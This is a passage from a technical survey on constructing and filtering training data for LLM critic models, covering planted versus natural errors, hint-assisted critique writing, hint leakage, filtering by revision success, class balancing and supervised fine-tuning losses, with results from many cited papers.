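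At first the model almost never recovers, so there are few successes to learn from, and GASP therefore also trains it on repairs. The model sees the original passage beside the polluted one and writes a short repair, then learns to produce that repair when it sees only the polluted passage. On MR-GSM8K, a test of finding and explaining the first wrong step in a given solution, Qwen3-8B scored 18.2% before training, 26.9% after self-play without repairs, and 95.1% after self-play with its own repairs. With repairs written by GPT-5, a stronger model, it scored only 40.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's wording, which is less likely under the smaller model and therefore harder to learn from. They report these scores mainly for problems that the model already solved reliably.

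### Planted errors against natural ones

McAleese and colleagues compared bugs planted in code with natural bugs that ChatGPT's ordinary reviewers had found. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. But the comparison makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are, because it leaves out the ones reviewers missed.

Planting bugs helped the people judging critiques. Two contractors comparing the same critiques agreed more often when they had a description of a reference bug. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on judgements about unmodified code, and these did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, as scored by GPT-4 rather than people. They think the less consistent judgements produced a worse reward model for training the critic. If so, the benefit came from having a reliable description of a bug. A natural bug would serve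 as well once someone had found and described it, but planting one takes less work.

However, the critic picked up the biases of its training data. After reinforcement learning, it tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones.

The CriticGPT experiment changed several things at once, since the unmodified code also contained fewer serious bugs. A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the errors' source. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, trained critics to detect when a model misquotes a table or leaves out a row. One critic learned from real errors that Qwen3-8B made on a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and the other from errors that a program planted using four rules. Both critics started from the same 4-billion-parameter model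 and were tested on natural errors that three models made on three datasets.

The critic trained on real errors improved in every combination of model and dataset. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 69.5 to 78.2. The critic trained on planted errors gained most on answers from the same model or questions from the same dataset as in its training data. It got worse on financial tables and on answers from Llama 4 Scout, which, unlike Qwen3-8B, doesn't write long chains of reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had learned peculiarities of the planted errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled both the real training errors and the test errors, so the critic trained on real errors may have gained a little from learning how Sonnet tends to label errors.

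Making planted errors more like natural ones may not be enough. Wu and colleagues trained small language models to correct themselves mid-solution. Their program replaced a correct step with a wrong one, and the model learned to flag the mistake and redo the step. For four-digit multiplication, they designed the errors after studying the mistakes such models make. When they sampled 10,000 planted errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, the samples included the model's exact mistake at least 95% of the time.

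The models still often missed their own mistakes. Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones. On small sudoku puzzles, where Wu and colleagues didn't measure the overlap, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. It did better at multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error, it often repeated the error.

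A likely explanation is that planted and natural errors occur at different kinds of steps. The program planted errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly, so the model would give the wrong number a low probability. Natural errors occur where the model gives the wrong number a high probability. A model that has learned to flag low-probability steps will catch planted errors and miss natural ones. This should matter most when a model checks its own work, as it did here. A separate critic doesn't necessarily give the same wrong steps a high probability, although critics often start from the same base model as the policy.

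GASP shows a similar gap. After training, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 98.7% of cases when GPT-5 had planted misleading text in a correct solution. When Li and colleagues showed it its own wrong answers, it fixed only 10.7%, up from 4.2% before training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the planted errors were in problems the model could solve reliably and its own errors were in problems it had just failed.

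SPC's results on natural errors are more encouraging but uneven. This table shows the percentage of right and wrong steps that the critic judged correctly on two more sets of human-labeled solutions. DeltaBench contains long solutions from reasoning models, while SPC's planted errors were all in short solutions.

| Critic | PRM800K, right steps | PRM800K, wrong steps | DeltaBench, right steps | DeltaBench, wrong steps |
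| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-play | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| After round 1 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| After round 2 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

On PRM800K, the final critic was better at both accepting right steps and catching wrong ones. On DeltaBench, it caught fewer wrong steps than before self-play, and its average accuracy rose only because it accepted more right steps. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same reinforcement learning on natural errors, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the planted errors.

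Planted errors can therefore teach a critic to find natural ones, but the skill transfers unreliably to new models and new kinds of text. They make most sense as a supplement to natural errors, which is how Mohsin and colleagues used them for their coding agent. A developer can also compare the types of planted and natural errors, then plant more of the types missing from the planted set, such as theorems applied without checking their conditions. But the developer needs the policy's own wrong answers to plant errors at the steps where the policy tends to go wrong.

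## Writing the critiques and corrections

A person or a model writes a critique of each collected answer. A full critique of a wrong answer identifies the first faulty step, explains why it is faulty, suggests how the policy could fix it and gives a verdict. Some developers also want a corrected answer. The writer usually has help that the trained critic won't have, such as a reference answer or test results. This help makes critiques easier to write and more accurate, but a critique that relies on it too heavily can't teach the critic to find the error without it.

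### What a critique has to contain

Critiques of step-by-step solutions usually stop at the first faulty step, because later steps build on it. However, in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found many solutions in which either of two neighboring steps could reasonably be called the first faulty one, so their tests accept a location within one step of the human label. A critic can also pick the right step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, one critic picked the same step as the human grader but then arrived at 22 handshakes when the answer was 12.

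Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave the annotators for *Shepherd* examples of good and bad critiques. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. The answer gives 48/2 as 22 and the total as 70 clips. Under the guidelines, the critique "48/2=24" is bad because it corrects the answer without justification. A good critique points to the wrong operation in the first step, corrects the result to 24 and updates the total to 72. For another problem, the critique "Missing steps" is bad because it names the type of error but not its location.

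A model trained on corrections without critiques learns to turn a question and a wrong answer into a right answer, which it can do by ignoring the wrong answer and solving the question afresh. It becomes a second solver, giving the policy an answer to copy instead of an explanation. Such a model can still be useful. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Self-Correct, in which a small corrector improved the answers of a much larger model. But a corrector can fix answers only to problems it can solve, while a critic may notice a contradiction in a proof it could never have written. Developers who have only corrections can produce the missing critiques by having a model compare each wrong answer with its correction.

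Developers disagree about whether a critic should also write corrections. Tang and colleagues train theirs to keep the original solution up to the error and then finish it correctly. Xie and colleagues ask only for an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a drawback of including the answer. The researchers told a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to stop its critique at the first error, but it often carried on and produced the right answer. With this critic, the policy's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 74% to 80%. The researchers listed this result separately because much of the gain could come from the critic solving the problems itself.

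### Human writers

Shepherd is a 7-billion-parameter critic that Meta built in 2023 for many kinds of text, from arithmetic to news summaries. Wang and colleagues hired expert annotators through an outside company at $8 per example. Each annotator saw the question, a correct answer and the answer to criticise, and sorted any errors into types such as arithmetic, faulty deduction and lack of common sense. Annotators could also report that the supposedly correct answer was wrong. Wang and colleagues removed those examples, along with comments about redundancy and about inconsistency with the question's context, which they found unhelpful.

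This left 1,317 examples, which cost about $10,500, excluding the discarded ones. At the same price per example, the 76,321 critiques that Xi and colleagues collected with AutoMathCritique would have cost about $610,000.

Shepherd's other source was free discussions on Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums, where users answer questions and others reply to the answers. Wang and colleagues treated these replies as critiques. Most replies are jokes, thanks or further questions, so the researchers looked for phrases such as "incorrect" and "beg to differ". They also collected replies after which the author had edited the answer, a sign that the criticism had some effect. They kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if its vote score was above 2 and higher than the answer's. Forum replies made up most of the roughly 8,000 training examples.

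Votes are a weak guarantee of accuracy. One training example concerns rounded corners in Internet Explorer. The answer says that Microsoft hasn't planned them for version 8, and repeats a rumor that version 8 will be the last for Windows XP. The reply calls this "obviously wrong" because version 9 should support them. It also denies that Internet Explorer is dying, which the answer never claimed, and asks someone to kill it. Readers may have voted for the reply because they too wanted the browser gone.

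Paid experts are more dependable than models, and they can describe faults in a summary or an argument that no program can check. For mathematics and code, where reference answers and tests are plentiful, models now write most of the critiques and corrections.

### Stronger models

Xi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write training critiques for a much smaller critic model. For wrong answers from ordinary repeated sampling, they gave GPT-4o only a correct reference answer. For wrong answers from steered sampling, they also told it where the error probably began. For planted errors, they gave it a full description of the error.

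When GPT-4o is given a full description of the mistake, it mainly has to explain it helpfully. With only a reference answer, it has to find the mistake itself, and the reference may not help much if it solves the problem differently. Xi and colleagues asked for critiques in two ways. In one, GPT-4o read the whole solution and named the first error. In the other, it judged one step at a time and stopped when it found an error, which is easier because each judgement covers less text.

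Crowdworkers checked five random samples of 100 records each and rated 1.2% of the records low-quality. Xi and colleagues had already filtered out critiques that didn't help the policy, so GPT-4o's first drafts were probably worse.

Tang and colleagues object that this approach costs money for every critique, limits the critic to flaws the stronger model can detect, and is unavailable to developers of the strongest model. These objections are weaker when the model writing the critiques gets a lot of help, because it can then be less skilled than the trained critic. The next methods all provide such help so that they don't need a stronger model.

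### Test results as hints

Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder both to write the critiques and as the starting point for their critic. They ran each program on its tests and turned the result into a hint, using one of four templates:

| Test result | Hint to the critique writer |
| --- | --- |
| Passes every test | The solution is correct, and brief positive feedback is recommended. |
| Fails every test | The solution is entirely wrong, and brief feedback asking for a fresh start is recommended. |
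| Passes some tests | The input, the expected output and the actual output |
| Runtime error | The block of code that failed and the error it raised |

Xie and colleagues prompt the writer to reason about the hint without ever mentioning it, and they discard critiques that mention it. They then delete the hint from the record. During training, the critic sees only the problem and the program, and learns to write the critique that the writer produced with the hint. This is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce its earlier output without the extra text that helped produce it.

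The policy could also read the test results directly, without a critique. Xie and colleagues compared the options on the same competitive programming problems as before, where the policy solved 7.88% at first:

| What the policy revised from | Repaired | Damaged | Solved after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results alone | 2.42% | 1.33% | 8.97% |
| A critique written without a hint | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
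| A critique written with a hint | 3.88% | 0.00% | 11.76% |

The critique adds to the raw results because its writer can work back from a failed test to the line responsible. The hint raised the final score by 3.40 points over critiques without one. Most of that gain, 1.82 points, came from no longer damaging correct programs, since the hint shows which programs are correct and the writer doesn't have to work it out.

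Giving a weak critique model the test results as a hint doesn't make up for its weakness. In a separate experiment with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the 32-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models both had the test results. Critiques from the larger model raised the policy's score by an average of 16% relative to its first attempts, while critiques from the smaller one lowered it by 14%. These averages are rough, because the policies solved so few problems that one extra solution could change a score by about 10%.

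The template for complete failure also looks crude. A program can fail every test because it prints its results in the wrong format, and the hint would still be to start again. The critic learns nothing about the actual bug from the resulting critique. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that fixed templates can't cover every situation, which is one reason they follow this stage with reinforcement learning.

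### Comparison with a correct solution

Most mathematics problems have no tests, but many have a reference solution. For Mirror-Critique, Yang and colleagues gave a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the question, the reference solution and the solution to be criticised. The model analysed that last solution step by step and ended with "True" or "False", and the researchers kept only the critiques whose verdict was right. They chose this method because critiques from a closed commercial model would have cost too much. It produced hundreds of thousands of records.

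A critique can reach the right verdict with faulty reasoning. Yang and colleagues had people check 30 critiques from each of their two datasets. They judged 80% and 77% to be accurate, so about a fifth had the right verdict but faulty reasoning. With only 30 examples, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave slightly higher ratings.

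Tang and colleagues use a similar comparison in a method called SCRIT, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writing critiques to train itself. When they first had the model criticise solutions without a reference, it tended to repeat each step and approve it, which they call rubber-stamping. In SCRIT, the model compares the solution with a correct one from another model and works in four stages:

1. It analyses the correct solution and notes the main concepts, the critical steps and likely pitfalls.
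2. It checks the other solution step by step and stops at the first error.
3. It states whether the solution is correct and, if not, where the first error is.
4. It corrects the solution, keeping the steps before the error.

The first stage makes the model work through the mathematics before it reads an argument that may mislead it. To test this, Tang and colleagues produced critiques of the same solutions with and without a reference, and trained a critic on each set. The critic trained on critiques written with a reference made right corrections 58.3% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the one trained without and 53.0% for the untrained model. Training on critiques of errors the model had planted itself lowered the score to 49.0%, apparently because those errors were simple and repetitive.

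The comparison is only as reliable as the reference. Tang and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, work out the reference answers, and kept those that a reward model scored highly. In a human check of 100 problems, about 85% of these answers were right. When a reference answer is wrong, solutions that reach it are labeled correct and right solutions are labeled incorrect. The critique writer then receives a plausible but mistaken solution as its guide and is told to explain where the right one failed.

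### Deliberate critiques, one step at a time

DeepCritic's critiques are longer and include checks of their own initial judgments. Its data starts from the human-labeled mathematics solutions in PRM800K. Yang, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique each step of these solutions separately, because models that review a whole solution at once tend to write a brief, uncritical comment on each step.

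They first show the model the whole solution and ask it to critique one step, repeating this for each step up to the first one that people had labeled wrong. The model often just repeats the step's calculation. They then show it this first critique and ask for a second, which must either check the step by another method or look for flaws in the first. They sample the second critique 16 times and pick one at random from the samples whose verdict matches the human label. If no sample matches for some step, they discard the whole solution.

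Finally, the model merges the two critiques of each step into one. Following two handwritten examples, it adds pauses and reflective phrases so that the result reads as if it had made a first judgement and then checked it. Joining the step critiques gives a critique of the whole solution. The finished set has about 4,500 solution critiques, which contain 27,806 step critiques.

In 1,303 of those step critiques, the second verdict corrected a wrong first verdict, which gives the critic examples of changing a verdict for a reason. The first critique had rejected 738 correct steps and approved 565 wrong ones. Wrong steps were much rarer in the data, so its error rate was higher on them, at 14% compared with 3% on correct steps. Both percentages would probably be higher for the original solutions, since the hardest steps were the most likely to have no matching second critique.

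The model that writes the critiques isn't shown the human label, so it can't copy it. But choosing from 16 attempts can select a critique that reached the right verdict by luck and argues for it poorly. If the model misjudges a step nine times out of ten, and the attempts are independent, there is still an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 reaches the right verdict.

An example in the paper shows that a poor argument can look convincing, though it comes from the finished critic rather than the training data. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If the first integer is *x* and the sum is *y*², then 4*x* + 12 = *y*². The solution correctly claims that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. Because *x* is even, *y* must be twice an odd number, such as 6 or 10, so the numbers 2 below and 2 above it are multiples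 of 4. The critic checks the claim in two ways, wrongly concludes that *y* only has to be even, and marks the step wrong, which is the intended verdict in the paper. A strict grader could object that the solution skipped the argument for the claim, but the critique rejects the claim itself. A check of the verdict alone would still count the critique as a success.

### Critiques of correct answers

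A correct answer needs a critique too, but there is no error to describe. The simplest critique is a short approval, which Xie and colleagues' template for passing programs calls for. Such an approval teaches the critic to leave correct programs alone, but contains little checking for the critic to imitate.

GPT-4o wrote the approving critiques in AutoMathCritique without a hint. They go through the solution step by step, so they at least show how to check a solution and find nothing wrong. DeepCritic's critiques of correct solutions show this in more detail, checking every step twice.

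SCRIT pairs each correct solution with a different correct one. This addresses the risk that a critique writer may treat any difference from the reference as a mistake. If one solution uses algebra and the other counts cases, the writer has to recognise that both work, and the critic learns from the resulting critique.

Shepherd's data also contains critiques that accept an answer and suggest improvements. Those taken from forums had to contain phrases such as "you're right" or "agree". Such critiques make sense for advice or summaries, which can nearly always be improved. They are riskier for mathematics and code, where a policy that acts on an optional suggestion may break a correct answer.

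### When a critique gives away the hint

Hint leakage happens when a critique contains a claim that its writer got only from the hint. The critic then has to learn to make the same claim without the hint.

In the most obvious cases, the writer refers to the hint directly, and a search for words such as "hint" or "reference" will find most of these. A writer can also state the right answer without deriving it, as people also do. In their guidelines, Wang and colleagues include a question about a conversation in which a man advises a woman to continue her dancing class. They reject the critique "Continue her dancing class" because it only copies the correct answer.

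Yang and colleagues give a Mirror-Critique example that comes close to this. Sixteen teams can each play one another once, which makes 120 possible games, and the problem asks for the fewest games such that among any three teams, two have played each other. The solution gives 65. The critique says the calculation should be 120 − 64 = 56, and that 64 is the largest number of games that can be left out. It doesn't show why that number is 64 or where the 65 came from. It also states that "the correct answer is 56", although the prompt had banned the phrase "correct answer". Everything in this part of the critique is true, so it would pass an accuracy check, but a critic can imitate it only by solving the problem or guessing.

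Tang and colleagues describe another sign of leakage, in which the writer approves every step and then rejects the final answer. The writer rejects the answer because it differs from the reference, without having found the error that caused the difference. A critic trained on such critiques learns to approve faulty steps and to reject final answers without grounds.

A short calculation shows why leakage leads to confident mistakes. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the answer, *h* for the hint and *c* for the critique. The writer produces critiques with probability *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*, *h*). The critic can't see *h*, so the best match it can learn is an average over the hints that seem possible:

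*q*(*c* | *x*, *y*) = Σₕ *p*(*h* | *x*, *y*) × *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*, *h*)

Suppose a critic can't tell certain programs apart, and 70% of them have a loop that stops too early while 30% are correct. The writer is given the test results, so it always reports the loop error for the first group and approves the second. SFT teaches the critic to reproduce both critiques in these proportions. It will report the loop error in a random 70% of the programs, and 30% of those reports will be about correct programs. Its verdicts will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, which is worse than the 70% it would get by calling every program wrong. The critic's wording won't show that it is guessing, because it learned from critiques written with the test results available.

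Xie and colleagues' results fit this account. Critiques written with the hint damaged no correct programs, but after SFT on such critiques, the critic damaged 3.03%, up from 1.82% before training. Leakage may not be the only cause, since SFT could also have made the critic more likely to suggest changes.

Instructions and word searches remove only the obvious cases. A developer can instead use the reference only to select finished critiques, as DeepCritic does with human labels. The writer then never sees the reference, but lucky guesses can be selected too. A developer could also have the writer criticise the same answer several times without the reference. If it never finds the error, the critique it wrote with the reference probably contains something that a critic of similar ability can't work out. Discarding all such critiques would leave only errors that the writer can already find,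 so the most useful critiques may be those of errors it finds occasionally.

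## Filtering and balancing the training set

Some critiques in any large collection are wrong, vague or useless to the policy. Developers filter out as many of these as they can before training, then adjust the mix of the remaining records.

### Testing critiques by their revisions

The main test of a critique is whether the policy, given the critique, revises its answer correctly. For AutoMathCritique, Xi and colleagues had the policy revise each wrong answer ten times from the same critique. They kept the critique if more than 30% of the revisions (at least four of the ten) were correct. They decided against a looser rule that keeps a critique if any revision is correct.

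If each revision is correct with probability *p*, and the revisions are independent, the looser rule keeps a critique with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The stricter rule keeps it with probability

Σₖ₌₄¹⁰ C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* revisions out of ten.

| Chance that a revision is correct | Kept if any of 10 is correct | Kept if at least 4 of 10 are correct |
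| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 89% | 12% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Suppose the policy ignores a useless critique but still gets the answer right 10% of the time. The looser rule keeps this critique with probability 0.65, and the stricter rule keeps it with probability 0.013. A good critique that leads to a correct revision 60% of the time still passes the stricter rule with probability 0.95, so the stricter rule discards few critiques of this quality.

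However, a fixed threshold works only if the policy rarely succeeds without help. Llama3-8B could solve most of AutoMathCritique's training questions. If a fresh attempt succeeds half the time regardless of the critique, a useless critique passes the stricter rule 83% of the time. A developer could correct for this by also having the policy revise without a critique, and keeping only critiques that clearly raise the success rate.

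### Vague critiques that pass

A correct revision doesn't show that the critique was responsible for it. "Check your calculations again" fits almost any wrong answer, yet a strong policy that receives it may find its mistake just from knowing there is one. A critique that gives away the answer also passes a filter based on correct revisions, because the policy can copy the answer.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore add a second check in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They have a small model criticise a larger model's answers, then use the critiques that survive filtering to train the larger model. A critique survives only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance under a rubric. A general critique can still pass, since a reminder to check a boundary case may be enough for a strong model. Jin and colleagues used both checks together in their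 training runs, so their results don't show how much the second one adds.

They also tested how much the choice of critique matters, using Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on difficult science questions. With 16 attempts per question, Phi-4 answered 83.84% of the questions correctly at least once. This rose to 90.40% when it revised each attempt using a critique of that attempt. The researchers then used a single critique per question for all 16 attempts. The result was 92.42% when they chose, where possible, a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 83.33% with critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones.

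Jin and colleagues conclude that good critiques can help with answers they weren't written for. That is useful to a policy but a warning sign in a critic's training data. A critique that works equally well for any answer may describe the question or give away the solution without identifying what is wrong with the particular answer it was written for.

Having a language model judge critiques isn't a safe replacement for the revision test. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes critics trained on pairs of critiques that a language model had ranked. These critics analysed errors thoroughly, but their suggestions tended to be vague, and they sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

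Checking only the verdict takes less compute because it requires no revisions. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts, after using rules to remove those that risked leaking the solution. Fine-tuning raised the model's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6% on answers to problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. But its critiques raised the policy's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%, because they often reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning or restated the problem instead of explaining what to fix. After further training with revision success as part of the reward, the critic raised the same policy's accuracy to 21.2%, so the policy was able to use better advice.

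### Filtering by human preference

For tasks such as open-ended conversation, there is no reference answer to check a revision against. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, filter critiques by whether they agree with human preferences instead. Their method, Critic-RM, starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have usually marked which answer is better. (For the mathematics questions, the better answer is the correct one.)

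Yu and colleagues have Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write ten critiques of each answer and score the answer from 1 to 10 with each critique. They keep a pair of answers only if the preferred one has the higher average score. The same model then either summarises the critiques of each answer or grades them, leaving only the best two. Yu and colleagues use this data to train a reward model that writes a critique before it scores an answer. Leaving out the filtering made the reward model less accurate, especially on difficult comparisons between chat answers.

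Agreement with a human preference is a weak test of a critique, because about half of the pairs would pass even if the scores were random. A pair can also pass on its average scores when several of its critiques are wrong, which is a reason for the second step. The filter also removes pairs where the model's scores contradict the human preference, including those from which the model could learn the most.

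### What audits found

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) collected critiques of mathematical answers, mostly from GPT-4 Turbo, and filtered them. To pass, a critique of a wrong answer had to mark some step as wrong, and a revision starting from that step had to reach the right answer. A critique of a right answer had to approve every step. If a critique failed, the model could try again, usually up to 16 times. After filtering, people checked a sample.

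Starting the revision at the marked step filters out critiques that mark a step after the real error, because the error stays in the solution. It doesn't filter out critiques that mark a correct step before the error, because the revision replaces everything from the marked step on. Retrying also makes the filter looser, because a useless critique gets more chances to pass by luck.

The audit covered 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones from each of two datasets. A critique of a wrong answer counted as valid only if it identified both the first wrong step and the reason it was wrong.

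| Share judged valid | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critiques of wrong answers | 86% | 85% |
| Revisions of wrong answers | 97% | 96% |
| Critiques of right answers | 100% | 92% |

On GSM8K, 14 of the 100 critiques of wrong answers were faulty, but only 3 of the revisions were. So at least 11 faulty critiques came with a valid revision, and the minimum is the same for MATH. This is direct evidence that filtering by revision success lets some bad critiques through.

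Bad critiques were more common in Mirror-Critique, which filtered by verdict alone. About a fifth of its critiques were faulty. Xi and colleagues reported the lowest rate, 1.2%, for AutoMathCritique, but the three audits used different standards and Xi and colleagues don't define "low-quality", so their figure may partly reflect lenient checking.

### Hard questions and rare errors

Filtering also changes which questions remain. For SCRIT, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had written the critiques, check the corrected solution that came with each one without seeing a reference solution. A critique passed only if the model found no error in the correction. About 342,000 of 665,000 critiques passed. The pass rate was 91.8% on GSM8K's grade-school problems but 27.1% on olympiad problems.

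The surviving critiques are therefore mostly about easier questions, while a policy needs the most help with hard ones. Revision tests have the same bias. A critique that raises the policy's success rate from 0% to 20% is valuable, but it passes the four-in-ten rule only 12% of the time. Developers can compensate by collecting more critiques of hard questions or limiting the number of easy ones. Yang and colleagues used only questions that the solver got right less than 60% of the time for the reinforcement learning stage of Mirror-Critique.

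Filtering probably removes some types of error more often than others. A policy can easily fix an arithmetic slip once it is pointed out, but it may be unable to replace a mistaken approach even with a good critique. This imbalance matters because critics can neglect errors that are rare in their training data, as CriticGPT did. Comparing the types of error before and after filtering would show which were removed most often.

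Using answers from several models adds variety. SCRIT's answers came from seven models, with at most 50,000 right and 50,000 wrong answers from each. The filter's pass rate ranged only from 48.9% to 57.4% across the models, so filtering hardly changed the mix of sources.

### Balancing right and wrong answers

If 80% of the answers in a dataset are wrong, a critic can reach 80% accuracy by labeling every answer wrong. Reinforcement learning can push a critic towards this behavior. Yang and colleagues first trained their Mirror-Critique verifier by rewarding correct verdicts on data with about 75% wrong answers. The verifier soon labeled almost every answer wrong.

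A critic that judges 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong answers correctly earns an average reward of 0.70, whatever the proportion of each. Always saying "wrong" would earn 0.75 on this data, but only 0.50 on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues switched to equal numbers, and the problem went away. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains models to check scientific answers, also balances its data for reinforcement learning, so that the verifier has to reason about each answer instead of relying on how common each verdict is.

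Imbalance also appears to cause trouble in supervised fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues collected their MATH data in two stages. The answers in the first stage came from GPT-4, and those in the second came from the model they were training, which acted as both policy and critic. They then compared training on each stage alone with training on both, using 500 test problems:

| Training data | Critiques of right answers | Critiques of wrong answers | Wrong answers detected | F1 for detecting wrong answers | Accuracy before revision | Accuracy after revision |
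| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | 1,606 | 69,775 | 93.7% | 76.5 | 53.2% | 41.2% |
| Stage 2 | 51,618 | 65,456 | 45.8% | 58.2 | 57.2% | 57.4% |
| Both | 53,224 | 135,231 | 73.7% | 69.7 | 57.6% | 57.8% |

Training on stage 1 alone, where 98% of the answers were wrong, gave the best F1 score and by far the worst revisions. The critic found nearly every wrong answer but, judging by its figures, also rejected roughly half of the right ones. F1 doesn't directly count the right answers a critic approves, so it partly hides this problem. The two stages also differ in which model wrote the answers, so the imbalance may not fully account for the worse revisions.

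Filtering can create or worsen an imbalance between right and wrong answers, so it makes sense to balance the data afterwards. In Stage 1, Zheng and colleagues started with 11,665 right answers and 78,409 wrong ones. After they collected and filtered the critiques, 14% of the right answers remained, compared with 89% of the wrong ones. SCRIT's answers were evenly split before filtering, but restoring a 1:1 ratio afterwards cut the data from 342,000 records to 170,000, which suggests that the filter had passed many more critiques of one kind than the other.

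Even when a training set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a critic may be able to score well without evaluating them. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% right answers, and half are hard, with 10% right answers. A critic can reach 90% accuracy by judging only the difficulty of the question. In RefCritic, Tang and colleagues avoid this by sampling eight answers to each problem, keeping at most one right answer and one wrong one, and discarding problems where all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

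One side can also have less variety than the other. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to verify its own answers without reference answers. It treats the model's most common answer to a question as right and its rarest as wrong, then trains on equal numbers of checks of each. The checks on the "right" side cover several different solutions, while those on the "wrong" side all cover the same one. The rarest answer may also be unusually easy to reject.

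A critic trained on equal numbers may be too suspicious of a strong policy. Suppose it notices something in an answer that is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, this one has a 75% chance of being wrong. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the chance is only 25%:

(3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.25

One remedy is to sample several critiques and send the answer back for revision only if nearly all of them reject it.

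### Keeping test questions out of the training data

A critic trained on a test question may reach the correct verdict by recalling the right answer instead of checking the reasoning. Developers therefore need to split training and test data by question. AutoMathCritique has about five critiques per question. If a developer set aside a random tenth of its records for testing, each test record would have a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.1⁴) of sharing its question with a training record.

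The same question can also appear in different words. For RefCritic, Tang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their training problems by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The same method can find training questions that closely resemble test questions. Yu and colleagues removed prompts from two of their sources that were similar to their test prompts.

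When a benchmark has more than one standard split, the training set of one can contain test problems from another. MATH originally had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, but a common alternative moves 4,500 of the test problems into the training set. Zheng and colleagues used this alternative for their main MATH results and tested on the remaining 500 problems. If someone tested that critic on the original 5,000 problems, 90% of them would be from its training data. For AGIEval, a collection of exam questions that overlaps with MATH's test set, they used a critic trained only on the original 7,500 problems.

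## Supervised fine-tuning on critiques

For a question *x*, an answer *y* and an example critique *c*, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

−Σₜ log *p*(*c*ₜ | *x*, *y*, *c*₁ … *c*ₜ₋₁)

which equals −log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*), the negative log-probability of the whole critique. The sum covers only the critique's tokens. Developers mask the question and the answer, meaning that they leave those tokens out of the loss. Without the mask, the critic would also learn to write the wrong answers it is supposed to criticise.

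A token that the critic gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.01. Suppose a critique has 300 tokens that add 0.3 each on average, for a total of 90. If the critic gives "right" and "wrong" equal probability, its verdict adds 0.69, less than 1% of the loss.

### Extra loss on the verdict

One remedy is to count the verdict separately. Ke and colleagues describe generative reward models as adding a second loss, −log *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*), where *v* is the verdict token. The papers behind this description differ in the details. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple version whose only target is "Yes" or "No", so the verdict is the entire loss. Their better version writes a critique first and then the "Yes" or "No". Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge that compares two answers, and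 split its loss into a critique term and a verdict term:

−log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) − log *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*, *c*)

Here *y* stands for both answers. This is the ordinary SFT loss for a text that ends with the verdict, because the probability of the whole text is the product of the two probabilities. Multiplying the second term by a weight above 1 makes the verdict count for more.

That probably helps less than expected. Before the verdict, the example critique usually includes a statement that some step is wrong, so "No" is easy to predict and the second term is close to zero. The hard decision comes earlier, at the words that first call a step right or wrong. The loss that Ke and colleagues describe avoids this problem because the verdict doesn't depend on the critique, but it trains the model to judge an answer before examining it.

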